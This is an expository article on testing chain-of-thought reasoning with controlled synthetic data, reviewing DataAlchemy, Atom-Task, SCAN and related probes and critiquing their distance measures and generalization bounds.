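# Testing the limits of chain-of-thought reasoning with controlled synthetic data

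## What is a controlled synthetic-data probe, and why build one?

A controlled synthetic-data probe is an experiment in which researchers generate a language model's training data themselves, so that they know exactly what the data contain, and then test the model on items that differ from the data in a chosen way. For example, the training data might include examples of shifting every letter of a string one place forward in the alphabet, so that CAB becomes DBC, and examples of reversing a string, so that CAB becomes BAC. No example does both. The researchers then ask the model to shift CAB and reverse the result. The correct output is CBD, which a careful learner could work out from the examples. Researchers use such probes to find out when step-by-step reasoning still works on problems that were not in the training data.

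### Training and testing

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in many of these experiments, single letters. Next-token training has the model predict each token in a sequence from the tokens before it, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the correct token more probable. To produce text, the model predicts one token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats.

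This loop explains why written steps can help. A chain of thought (CoT) consists of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer, and the trace is those steps without the answer. In the example above, the trace is DBC and the answer is CBD. Once DBC is part of the text, the model only has to reverse a string it can read. Without the trace, it has to get from CAB to CBD directly.

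Training from scratch starts with random parameters, so the model learns only from the experimenters' data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further on worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used SFT and then RL on string functions in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*. They sampled ten worked solutions to each problem, fine-tuned the model on those that ended in the correct string, and then ran RL with a reward based only on the final string, not the steps.

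A test item is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, even if that exact item is new. For example, if training covered shifts of random three-letter strings, shifting a three-letter string that wasn't in the training data is an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution (OOD) item comes from a different distribution. A request to shift a string and then reverse it is OOD if training showed each operation only by itself.

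For a commercial model, outsiders usually cannot tell which of the two a test item is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found training data among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the indicators also changed. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the evaluations it uses to test its models.

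There is direct evidence that such overlap occurs. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 software problems from real code repositories, and developers long used it to compare models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes using one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or word-for-word details of the problem. For one task, Google's model needed only the task's identifier to do so. A correct answer from these models might therefore reflect skill, memory or both.

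Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, raise the same problem for composition, which means applying several operations in sequence. A large pre-trained model that handles a combination correctly may have composed the operations, or it may have seen the combination in training. Failures are ambiguous too. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, pointed out that a model may fail on natural language because its training data did too little to encourage composition, even though the model could have learned it.

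### What synthetic data gain and give up

Synthetic data remove most of this ambiguity. The researchers have a complete list of the training combinations, so they can be certain that a test combination is not among them. A program that applies the operations also supplies the correct answer and every correct intermediate step. Real tasks are harder to score. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, it found that 59.4 percent had material faults in their tests or descriptions, and many of those tests rejected working solutions. With letter strings, researchers can check the trace and the answer separately and avoid disputes about what counts as correct.

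Control over the data also lets researchers change one factor and hold the rest constant. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) does this with Atom-Task, a task built from five operations on short symbol sequences. For each operation, the researchers made a training set that includes it in one-step examples but leaves it out of all longer ones, a change nobody could make to the text of the internet. If accuracy on longer chains then drops, the likely cause is the lack of training examples that combine the operation with other steps.

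The control is weaker when the experiment starts from an existing model, as that one did. The researchers know the fine-tuning data completely, but not the earlier training data, and if those data included a lot of computer code, they surely included examples of string reversal. Only training from scratch avoids this problem, and it generally means using much smaller models.

Synthetic data also leave out much of what makes reasoning hard. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) concede in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that their letter strings may not capture the richness and ambiguity of natural language. A handful of string operations also covers only a narrow range of what people ask models to do.

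Of the things a synthetic probe leaves out, the choice between approaches is the most directly relevant to reasoning. Kong and colleagues describe problem solving as choosing a plan, deciding which intermediate result to use next, and carrying out a local operation. A prompt that asks the model to apply one named function to the output of another already supplies the plan. Someone facing an unfamiliar mathematics problem has to find the plan themselves. A probe can therefore show that a model fails to carry out a given plan, but success is weak evidence that the model could have found that plan on its own. Kong and colleagues call synthetic tasks a tool for isolating causes and "not a substitute for real benchmarks".

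Some probes include some natural language while still controlling the structure of the problem. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses an arithmetic task of this sort that Zhang and colleagues introduced earlier. A program generates a graph in which the nodes are quantities and the arrows show which quantity depends on which, then turns the graph into a mathematics problem that reads like ordinary language. The number of arrows sets how much reasoning the problem takes, and the experimenters still know the solution and its length.

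### Task, length and format

Zhao and colleagues sort departures from the training data along three axes, which also fit most of the other probes. The task axis covers new operations and new combinations of old ones, such as shift-then-reverse after training on each alone. The length axis covers longer inputs and longer chains of steps. For example, a model trained on four-letter strings gets a string of five, or a model trained on only two operations in a row gets three. The format axis covers changes to how the question looks, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a token in the prompt.

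The axes describe how a test item differs from training, but not whether it can be solved. An ideal learner could work out the answer to shift-then-reverse from the training data alone. If the prompt instead asks for an operation named "f2" and no training example showed what f2 does, the task has also changed, but the model has nothing to reason from, so a wrong answer is weak evidence about its reasoning. Format changes can cause the same problem. A stray letter in the prompt could be noise to ignore or part of the string to transform, depending on a convention that the training data may never have shown. A low out-of-distribution score should therefore count against a model only if the training data determined the answer.

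### History: SCAN and the string-editing tests

Tests of this design are older than chain of thought. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions ("jump left" means a left turn and then a jump). They trained recurrent networks, then a standard design for such tasks, and varied how they divided the commands between training and test. With a random division, the best network got 99.8 percent of the unseen commands right. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8 percent. When the training data included "jump" only by itself and the test used composed commands such as "jump twice", the best score was 1.2 percent. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3 percent, apparently because many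 other training commands also involve a left turn. Adding 8 different composed "jump" commands to the training data raised the score on the rest to 38.3 percent, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4 percent. Lake and Baroni granted that the failures could be a trivial reminder that training and test data should come from the same distribution, but answered that the training commands held enough evidence for the rules. They were less sure about the case where "jump" appeared only by itself, since a network might have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) confirmed their conclusions with tests that recombine familiar words. But *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) showed that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalization it was meant to test, and that models which do well on it may do poorly at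 turning the actions back into commands.

Hupkes and colleagues came closer to today's probes with a string-editing task, in which "repeat A B C" yields A B C A B C and operations can be nested. Their five tests measured whether a network recombines known parts, copes with longer inputs, treats synonyms alike, builds its output from the smaller parts upward, and prefers rules to exceptions. The first three correspond to the task, length and, more loosely, format axes. Of the three designs they compared, the transformer, which today's language models use, did best on most tests. It got 92 percent of ordinary test items right, 72 percent when the items contained pairs of adjacent functions withheld from training, and 50 percent when the inputs were longer than in training. When an invented synonym replaced a word, the transformer's output stayed the same 98 percent of the time if both words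 had been equally common in training, and 90 percent if one had occurred only in very short inputs. These results come from small networks that wrote no intermediate steps, so they don't show how writing such steps would have changed performance.

### The disagreement

Recent probes conflict on that point. Zhao and colleagues trained models to write out their steps in DataAlchemy, their letter-string environment, and concluded that CoT reasoning is "a brittle mirage when it is pushed beyond training distributions". In one test, they paired operations the model had already practiced in a new way, and the share of outputs that exactly matched the correct one fell to 0.01 percent.

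Liang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an existing open model, on three-step chains and tested it on nine-step chains. The version trained to write the intermediate results before the answer got 79 percent right, while the version trained to give only the final answer got 5 percent.

An existing model's head start cannot be the whole explanation. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, had already found that transformers trained only on synthetic data generalized widely to new combinations, and Zhao and colleagues found that existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters were brittle after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has not settled the matter either. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on single skills often improved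 those skills but did not reliably improve performance on tasks that combine them. Training on the combined tasks substantially improved performance on those tasks and largely preserved or improved the single skills.

Pruthi and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to how researchers split combinations between training and test, often at random or ad hoc. In their experiments, the accuracy of both direct and step-by-step models fell steadily as coverage got worse, meaning that the training data showed operations in fewer of the positions and next to fewer of the neighbors used in the test. If they are right, part of the dispute over reasoning comes from differences in training sets. DataAlchemy's main experiments use two operations, which allow only four ordered pairs, so withholding one pair removes a quarter of the possible evidence. Atom-Task has five operations, and each written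 step also records which operations remain. Comparing the two headline numbers is not enough to tell which of these differences matters.

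## How is DataAlchemy built, and how is distance from training data measured?

DataAlchemy's data consist of short strings of capital letters, a few operations on them, and the results. Zhao and colleagues use DataAlchemy to argue that chain-of-thought reasoning gets worse as test items move further from the training data. Their paper, first released in August 2025 and published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, defines a general measure of this distance, with an accompanying theorem, and a separate measure for each of the task, length and format axes.

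### Letters, operations and traces

Most of the experiments use strings of four letters, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976. The tests of string length use strings of two letters (676 possible) to six letters (about 309 million possible).

DataAlchemy has three operations. ROT-13, which the paper labels f1, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The cyclic shift, f2, moves every letter one place along the string, and the letter at the end wraps around to the other end. The third, f3, reverses the string, but the main experiments don't use it.

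A two-step item starts with a prompt such as A P P L [F1] [F2], which means "apply f1 to APPL, then apply f2 to the result". ROT-13 turns A into N, P into C and L into Y, so the first step gives NCCY. The cyclic shift then moves the first letter to the end, giving CCYN. The training text contains the prompt, a marker that opens the trace, the intermediate string NCCY with the remaining operation ([F2]), a marker that opens the answer, and finally CCYN. One-step items have no trace. Longer chains have one intermediate string for every operation except the last.

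Zhao and colleagues define f2 as a shift to the right, so that APPLE becomes EAPPL, but most of the sample items they print shift the letters to the left, as in the example above. A rightward shift would change that answer to YNCC. The direction does not affect the task's difficulty.

Applying ROT-13 twice returns the original string. ROT-13 changes only which letters appear, and the cyclic shift changes only their positions, so their order does not affect the answer. Shifting APPL first gives PPLA, and ROT-13 turns that into CCYN again. A model can therefore reach the right answer by the wrong steps. The researchers added reversal to rule this out. Shifting APPL and then reversing it gives ALPP, but reversing it and then shifting it gives PPAL.

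The models trained from scratch range from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and use two standard designs, GPT and LLaMA. The default is a GPT-style model with four layers and about 68,000 parameters, tiny even by 2019 standards. The researchers train for ten passes over the data, generate text with almost no randomness, and average results over three runs.

The default model is too small to memorize its task string by string. A table with an arbitrary four-letter answer for each of the 456,976 strings would take about 8.6 million bits, and the model's 68,000 parameters, at 32 bits each, hold about 2.2 million. If the model gets every in-distribution string right, it must have learned something more compact than a table, such as a substitution for each letter and a rule for where each letter goes. The experiments test how far what it learned carries over to other prompts.

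### Total variation distance and the bound

Total variation distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. To calculate it, take the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions P and Q give to each possible item z, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no item has positive probability under both. Suppose the training data contain the four ordered pairs of f1 and f2 equally often, and the test contains only f1 followed by f1. The probability of that pair differs by ¾, and the probability of each of the other three differs by ¼, so the distance is ¾. If the training data leave out f1 followed by f1, the distance is 1.

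Zhao and colleagues build their theorem on this distance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the model's expected loss on the test distribution, where a higher loss means a worse output. R̂_train is its average loss on the n training samples. B is the largest possible loss on one item, which is a problem with its full solution, including the trace. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions of these items. The last term accounts for random variation in the training sample, and δ is the accepted probability that the inequality fails.

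If each wrong output counts as a loss of 1 and each correct output as 0, then B = 1 and the expected loss is the error rate. With 400,000 training samples and δ = 0.05, the last term is only about 0.002. If a tenth of the test items are of a kind that never appeared in training and the rest follow the training distribution, then Δ = 0.1. If the model also makes no errors in training, the bound limits the test error to about 20 percent.

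The proof splits the gap between test loss and measured training loss into two parts. The first is the change in expected loss from the training to the test distribution. Total variation between the two distributions limits this change. The second is the difference between the expected loss on the training distribution and the average loss on the training samples. The proof limits this difference with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent draws differs from its mean.

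The factor of 2 is unnecessary. When the loss lies between 0 and B, a shift of size Δ can raise the expected loss by at most BΔ, because a model can at worst fail on every new item. In the example, the limit falls from about 20 percent to about 10 percent.

### Where the bound stops being informative

Since no loss exceeds B, the bound as printed gives no information once Δ reaches ½. Without the factor of 2, the threshold would be Δ = 1, which is the value in most of DataAlchemy's tests. The prompt names the operations, so if a sequence of operations never occurs in training, every prompt that contains it has zero probability under the training distribution. The same is true of every five-letter string when all the training strings have four letters.

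Total variation distance therefore cannot rank these tests. For a model trained only on f1 followed by f2, the distance is 1 both for a small change, such as swapping the two operations, which leaves the correct answer the same, and for a drastic one, such as doubling the length of the string and using an operation the model has never seen. So the theorem cannot support the claim that accuracy falls as distance grows, at least for new tasks and lengths, where the distance is already at its maximum.

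The printed bound is somewhat informative on the format axis, where the researchers alter each token of the prompt with a certain probability. For a seven-token prompt and a probability of 5 percent, about 70 percent of prompts stay intact and Δ is about 0.3. At 10 percent, fewer than half stay intact, and the bound is already uninformative.

Even where Δ is small, the theorem sets an upper limit on the error but does not predict that the error will be large. A model that had learned ROT-13 and the cyclic shift perfectly, and applied them in whatever order the prompt specified, would make no errors at any distance, and the inequality would still hold. The proof also does not use any property of transformers or of written steps. It would apply equally to a model that gives only the final answer, so it cannot explain why a chain of thought in particular should fail.

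The proof also has a gap because it applies Hoeffding's inequality to a model fit to the samples, while the inequality requires a model fixed before the samples are drawn. For example, a lookup table that stores the correct answers for 1,000 random training strings and returns nonsense for every other string has an average training loss of 0. Hoeffding's inequality, applied as in the proof, would limit its error on the training distribution to about 4 percent, but its actual error is at least 99.7 percent.

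The simplest standard way to close the gap is to measure the loss on fresh strings not used in training, which DataAlchemy can easily generate. Another is to prove a bound that holds for every model in a class, including whichever one training selects, as Liang and colleagues do in their own analysis. PAC-Bayes bounds instead add a penalty for how far training has moved the model from a starting distribution chosen before seeing the data, and *Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought* uses one to limit the error that comes from pretraining. The gap undermines the theorem as stated but not DataAlchemy's accuracies, which were measured in tests.

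An earlier version of the paper left the choice of distance open and gave KL divergence and Wasserstein distance as examples. KL divergence, another common measure of how two distributions differ, would not have helped, since it becomes infinite when the training items have zero probability in the test distribution. Wasserstein distance might have helped, because it is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so two distributions with no items in common can still be near or far apart. But it requires a distance between individual items, and there is no obvious choice for these prompts, since replacing one operation changes a single token of the prompt and may change every letter of the answer.

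### The task, length and format measures

The separate measures for the three axes might fill this gap, since they can take different values for tests that all have a total variation distance of 1, but each measure has its own problem.

For the task axis, Zhao and colleagues count what is new in a test item:

TGC = α × (new letters) + β × (new operations) + γ × (1 if the sequence is new, otherwise 0) + C

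TGC stands for task generalization complexity. A letter is new if it never appeared in the same position in training. α, β and γ weight each kind of novelty, and C is a constant for the task. The formula does not specify values for these four.

A second theorem limits the probability of a correct chain to exp(−κ(TGC − τ)), where κ is a positive decay rate and τ is a threshold beyond which reasoning supposedly fails exponentially. The proof sets τ = ln(π₀)/κ, where π₀ is the probability of success when nothing is new. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and τ cannot be positive. If π₀ is 0.9 and κ is 0.5, for example, τ is about −0.21. TGC is a count of new parts and starts at 0, so every item is at or beyond the threshold, even one with nothing new. Substituting τ back into the formula gives π₀ × exp(−κ × TGC), which declines smoothly and has no threshold.

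The exponential shape is also a consequence of the proof's assumptions rather than a finding. The proof assumes that each new part independently multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1, so the chance decays exponentially as parts are added.

The count can still serve as a rough ordering, but it misses differences that matter. Consider three ways to train a model before testing it on f1 followed by f1:

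| Training data | What is new in the test | Score (leaving out C) |
|---|---|---|
| The other three pairs of f1 and f2 | The sequence | γ |
| f1 followed by f2 only | The sequence | γ |
| f2 followed by f2 only | The sequence and both uses of f1 | 2β + γ |

The top two rows have the same score, although the top one shows f1 in both positions and the middle one only in the first. Zhao and colleagues put these rows in different categories, "composition" and "partial out-of-distribution". By their definition, the partial category requires at least one operation that was absent from training. f1 is not new in the middle row, so that row belongs in the same category as the top one.

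In the bottom row, the answer can't be determined because the training data never show what f1 does. The score only increases by 2β in this case, which treats an impossible question as a somewhat harder one.

The length measure starts from a formula for the error at test length L:

ε(L) = ε₀ + (1 − ε₀) × (1 − exp(−(L − L_train)² / 2σ²))

Here ε₀ is the error at the training length L_train, and σ sets how quickly the error rises on either side of it. The researchers choose σ to fit the measured errors. They then define the length distance as the excess error, ε(L) − ε₀, or any function of it that starts at 0 and never decreases. This is circular, because the distance is supposed to predict the error but has to be calculated from it. If we substitute the excess error for Δ in the general bound and count wrong outputs as 1, the bound becomes the original error plus twice the increase, which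 holds for any model whose error has increased.

The formula has one testable prediction, that a string one letter too short causes as much error as a string one letter too long. Exact match is a poor test of this in DataAlchemy because the model trained on four letters scored 0 at every other length.

For the format axis, an embedding function turns each prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The measure uses the cosine similarity between the vectors of the test prompt and the most similar training prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The distance is 1 minus this similarity, or a non-decreasing function of that difference.

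The measured similarity then depends on the embedding. A simple embedding counts how often each token occurs. With the prompt A P P L [F1] [F2], adding one meaningless token gives a similarity of 0.94 to the original, and so does deleting [F2], after rounding, even though the addition leaves the question unchanged and the deletion removes half of it. Swapping [F1] and [F2] gives a similarity of exactly 1, because the counts do not change. An embedding that records positions and one from a large language model would each give different numbers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge part of this dependence, noting that the effect of an inserted token depends on how sensitive the embedding is to unknown symbols.

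They also state that the length and format distances can be used directly in the general bound. But they prove the bound for total variation distance, which neither measure is, so a format distance of 0.06 does not limit the error to 12 percent.

### Displacement

Researchers should be able to calculate a good distance measure for these experiments before the test, without using the model's errors. It should also distinguish test data close to the training data from test data far from it, even when training and test data share no items. Ramesh and colleagues have a measure that meets these conditions in their own setting.

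The models apply five functions in a row to a string of six tokens. Each function replaces every token with another according to a fixed one-to-one table. The researchers assign four functions to each of the five positions, and every position can also hold the identity function, which leaves the string unchanged. In the basic training data, each assigned function appears only in its assigned position. This imitates a common bias in real text, where, for instance, multiplication mostly involves numbers of one to three digits.

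Displacement is the number of positions in a composition that hold a function from a different home position. If the functions come from home positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order, the displacement is 0. If the third and fourth functions are swapped, it is 2. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 compositions with every function in its home position, and 21⁵, or about 4.1 million, if any of the 21 functions can go in any position.

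A model trained on the 21 single functions and 10 longer compositions did well on nearly all of the 3,125 compositions at displacement 0, but its accuracy fell as more functions moved out of place. Accuracy also fell as more of the five positions held something other than the identity, so displacement does not capture all of the difficulty. Adding 100 out-of-order compositions to the training data was of limited help. All of these models wrote out their intermediate results, so working step by step did not prevent the decline.

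Displacement makes sense only when each function has a fixed position in the training data. In DataAlchemy's composition test, the model trained on the other three pairs of functions before being asked to apply f1 twice. It had already seen f1 in both first and second position, so neither use of f1 was displaced, but it still got almost every chain wrong. The training data never showed f1 followed by f1, and displacement does not measure that gap in coverage.

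### Discrepancy between steps

Zhao and colleagues measure a problem's distance from the training data by comparing whole problems, while Liang and colleagues compare individual steps. A problem that is new as a whole can therefore be close to the training data by Liang and colleagues' measure, if the model has practiced every step it requires.

Their theory covers the case where the practiced steps differ from the required ones by adding a discrepancy term for each step:

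disc(D, Q) = the maximum of |R_D(ψ) − R_Q(ψ)| over all models ψ in the class

Q is the distribution of that step in the training data, D is its distribution in the target problem, and R is the expected loss of a model ψ under each. The discrepancy is therefore the largest change in loss that the shift could cause for any model of the kind in question. The full bound on the loss for the final answer is

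(Bk / log 2) × [Σ R̂ᵢ + 2T × 𝓡 + 3B√(2T log(4/δ) / n) + Σ discᵢ]

where T is the number of steps, k is the number of tokens the model writes per step, n is the number of training samples per step, and R̂ᵢ is the average training loss on step i. 𝓡 is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well models in the class can fit random labels. This is the term that makes the bound valid for a trained model, and DataAlchemy's proof has no equivalent. B is again the largest possible loss. Ordinary next-token loss has no upper limit, so Liang and colleagues cap it by treating very small probabilities as if they were a fixed small number.

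Discrepancy is a finer measure than total variation. It never exceeds B times the total variation distance, and it can be much smaller. If every model in the class does equally well on two sets of steps, the discrepancy is 0 even if the sets have no item in common. But for a large transformer, the class probably includes a parameter setting that gets the training steps right and the new ones wrong. One such model is enough to push the discrepancy close to its maximum, even if training would never produce it.

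In the main experiment, the written steps in Atom-Task list the remaining operations. Training data made up of three-step chains never includes a list of eight, so the early steps of a nine-step chain are new to the model. The discrepancy term covers this in principle, but its value depends on the worst model in the class, not the one the researchers trained.

The bound is also far too loose to explain the model's success. It improves on the trivial limit B only if the sum in square brackets is less than log 2 / k, which is about 0.35 when each step has two tokens and less for longer steps. With nine steps, δ = 0.05 and a generous 5,000 samples for each step, the sampling term alone is at least 0.52. Liang and colleagues present the result mainly as a description of how error scales with the number of steps and samples, and it is more useful for that. As a guarantee for a particular experiment,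 it is as uninformative as DataAlchemy's bound at Δ = 1. Neither theorem could have predicted the result it accompanies, which was a failure for DataAlchemy and a success here.

### Density shifts and support shifts

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) starts by distinguishing two kinds of shift that total variation distance does not clearly separate. The distinction depends on a distribution's support, the set of items with positive probability. In a density shift, training and test have the same support but different frequencies, as when a rare type of problem becomes common. In a support shift, the test items lie outside the training support. DataAlchemy's new sequences and new string lengths are support shifts.

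In the program synthesis task, a model receives 1,000 input-output pairs from an unknown arithmetic program and has to write a program that reproduces all of them. The programs have one variable, x, and use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. The researchers generated every program with up to six operators and removed those that did not yield enough valid outputs, which left about 7 million.

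They then placed each program in two spaces. Programs are close in the semantic space if the graphs of their outputs have similar shapes, and close in the syntactic space if their code has a similar structure. Two programs can be close in one space and far apart in the other. For example, x and (x + x) − x compute the same function with different code, while changing one operator can alter the graph completely.

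To study density shifts, the researchers drew training sets of a million programs in three ways. A semantic sample spreads evenly over the space of behaviors, a syntactic sample over the space of structures, and a diverse sample over groups of programs that compute the same function. They trained a separate transformer on each and tested it on 1,000 held-out programs of each kind. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved in a single attempt.

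| Training sample | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Semantic | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Syntactic | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

Training on the semantic sample gave the best score on its own kind of test, but the score fell by about two-thirds on other tests. Training on the diverse sample gave nearly the same score on every test. A change in frequencies can therefore cause a large drop even when the set of possible programs stays the same, and the composition of the training data determines how large the drop is.

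To test support shifts, Voigt and colleagues drew a boundary around the 80 percent of programs nearest the center of each space. They trained models on programs inside the boundary, then tested them on other programs inside and outside it. In the semantic space, the models solved 13.1 percent in both cases. In the syntactic space, they solved 18.8 percent inside and 13.0 percent outside, a relative loss of about 30 percent. Larger models did better overall, but the syntactic gap widened.

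The total variation distance is 1 for both shifts, since training never covers the region beyond the boundary. Yet only one of them lowered the score, by almost a third. This is good evidence that the effect of a shift depends on how the test items are new, which a single number for the distance between distributions will not capture.

Distance to individual training examples was somewhat more informative. When the researchers tested models on a different kind of sample from the one used in training, the problems the models solved were on average closer to their nearest training example than the problems they failed. Voigt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models interpolate between known programs rather than compose new ones from first principles, which is close to the view of Zhao and colleagues. On the diverse test, however, almost every problem had a close training example,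 and solved and failed problems were equally close, so distance does not explain all the failures.

Like the format measure, these distances depend on how the researchers turn items into numbers, here 32 per program in each space. Because their code is unusual, programs outside the syntactic boundary may also be harder to write even for a model trained on similar examples, and this may account for part of the 30 percent loss. The main limitation for the dispute over chain of thought is that the models wrote their programs without intermediate steps. Voigt and colleagues leave open whether such steps would reduce the loss from either kind of shift.

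## What did DataAlchemy find when the task was new?

DataAlchemy's models write out their intermediate steps, but they almost never produced a correct chain when the prompt required a sequence of operations missing from training. Zhao and colleagues compared four scenarios that differ only in their training data. The test in each is to apply f1 (ROT-13) twice to a four-letter string.

| Scenario | Sequences in training | Exact match | Edit distance |
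|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | f1 then f1 | 100% | 0 |
| New composition | f1 then f2; f2 then f1; f2 then f2 | 0.01% | 0.133 |
| Partly unseen | f1 then f2 | 0% | 0.167 |
| Unseen | f2 then f2 | 0% | 0.300 |

Exact match here requires every token of the trace and the answer to be right. Edit distance is the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the output, divided by its length. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning does not carry over to new tasks, even when a task only recombines operations the model has learned well.

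### Could a learner have known the answer?

These failures count against the models only if the training data determined the right answer. Examples alone never determine the answer to a new case, because a rule like "do this for the prompts in the examples and something else for all others" fits any set of examples. An ideal learner therefore also needs some preferences, and two modest ones are enough here. It should take a label such as [F1] to mean the same operation wherever it appears, and it should prefer rules without exceptions.

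These preferences don't help in the unseen scenario. The label [F1] never occurred in training, so no learner could know what it means. The score of 0 was therefore inevitable and isn't evidence about reasoning.

The partly unseen scenario is only slightly better. Every training prompt ends in [F1] [F2], so a model can ignore the labels, always rotate the letters and then shift them, and make no errors. The data contain no case in which a different label led to a different operation, though a careful person might notice that [F1] is gone from the list after the rotation and guess that it names the rotation. One failed chain shows the model following this rotate-then-shift order. Given HUSP and the labels [F1] [F1], it correctly rotated the string to UHFC, but then listed [F2] as the remaining operation, although the prompt contains no [F2], and shifted the letters to get HFCU instead of the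 correct answer, HUSP.

The in-distribution task has a clearly determined answer, but it is easier than it looks. Applying ROT-13 twice restores the original string, so the correct answer is always the string in the prompt. A model could score 100 percent by rotating once for the trace and then copying the prompt.

That leaves the new composition as the scenario that carries most of the argument.

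### The new composition, worked through

Zhao and colleagues also ran this test with the two operations swapped. They trained the model on f1 then f1, f1 then f2, and f2 then f1, and tested it on f2 then f2. The full-chain score was again 0.01 percent. This version is easier to interpret because the correct answer differs from the original string.

For the prompt A P P L [F2] [F2], the correct chain shifts APPL to PPLA, lists [F2] as the remaining operation, and shifts again to get PLAP. The model's reasoning traces were right 100 percent of the time, but its answers were right 0.01 percent of the time, so every error came in the last step.

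In training, [F2] in first place was always followed by [F1]. Two rules for choosing the second operation therefore fit all the data:

| Labels in the prompt | Second operation in training | "Apply the operation still listed" | "After [F2], apply f1; otherwise apply the operation still listed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [F1] [F1] | f1 | f1 | f1 |
| [F1] [F2] | f2 | f2 | f2 |
| [F2] [F1] | f1 | f1 | f1 |
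| [F2] [F2] | (test only) | f2 | f1 |

A model that learned the rule in the last column would rotate PPLA instead of shifting it, and answer CCYN. A failed chain from the original version of the test, which applied f1 twice, shows this kind of substitution. For the string AAAD, the model wrote the correct intermediate string NNNQ and correctly listed [F1] as the remaining operation. It then answered NNQN, which is NNNQ shifted by one place. In that model's training data, [F2] had always followed [F1] when [F1] came first.

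The score of 0.01 percent is strong evidence that the model made this substitution almost every time. The two rules give the same answer only when rotating the intermediate string has the same effect as shifting it. For that, each letter must be 13 places in the alphabet from its neighbor, as in ANAN or BOBO. The first letter fixes the other three, so there are 26 such strings among the 456,976, or about 0.006 percent, which rounds to 0.01. If the model had been writing random letters, it would have been right about once in 456,976 tries, which rounds to 0.00. Zhao and colleagues themselves trace the few correct answers to strings like ANAN. (Their text puts the share at 0.1 percent, but their table has 0.01, and the count supports the table.)

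Whether the data determined the answer depends on the preferences above. "Apply the operation still listed" uses one label and has no exceptions, while the competing rule uses both labels. An ideal learner with even a mild preference for simpler rules would have chosen correctly. This failure is therefore informative, unlike the one in the unseen scenario. It shows that this training led a small transformer to tie the second operation to the first. The model might have succeeded if the data had also included [F2] followed by some third operation, because "after [F2], apply f1" would then have been false.

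The gap in the data cannot be the full explanation either, because the same gap affects the first step. In training, whenever [F2] came second, the first operation was f1. The rule "if [F2] comes second, start with f1" therefore fits the data as well as "start with the operation listed first", but it would have produced a wrong trace. The model also had to choose which label to write after the first step, and in training it had only written [F1] after an initial [F2]. It made both choices correctly on essentially every test string and failed only on the third.

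This is odd, because by then the model had already written what it needed. If it had based its answer only on its own trace, the input would have been a four-letter string followed by [F2], which was familiar from training and always called for a shift. The theory of Liang and colleagues predicts that a model will succeed on a new sequence if it uses only its trace and each single step is in-distribution. The wrong answers imply that the model was also using the original prompt, where the pair [F2] [F2] was new. Hiding the prompt before the model writes its answer would be a simple test of this explanation.

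### Right answers from wrong traces

The results reverse when a model is trained on only one order of f1 and f2 and tested on the other. It then gets 100 percent of the answers right but 0 percent of the reasoning traces.

If the model has trained only on f1 followed by f2 and receives A P P L [F2] [F1], it still rotates first, writes NCCY with [F2] remaining, and then shifts to get CCYN. The prompt puts the shift first, so the intermediate step should be PPLA with [F1] remaining. The answer is still correct because these two operations give the same result in either order. The traces show that the model ran the sequence from training regardless of the order of the labels, but anyone who scored only the answers would report perfect generalization to a new order.

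These traces may be perfectly faithful in the usual sense, which is that they reflect how the model actually got its answer, though Zhao and colleagues call them unfaithful. The model seems to have rotated and then shifted, and the trace records those steps. The trace is wrong only as a response to the prompt. In the new-composition test, the model listed one operation and then carried out another, which is a much clearer mismatch between trace and answer.

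The researchers repeated the tests with the shift and reversal, f3, for which the order does matter:

| Sequences in training | Test | Trace correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| f2 then f3 | f3 then f2 | 0% | 0% |
| f3 then f2 | f2 then f3 | 0% | 0% |
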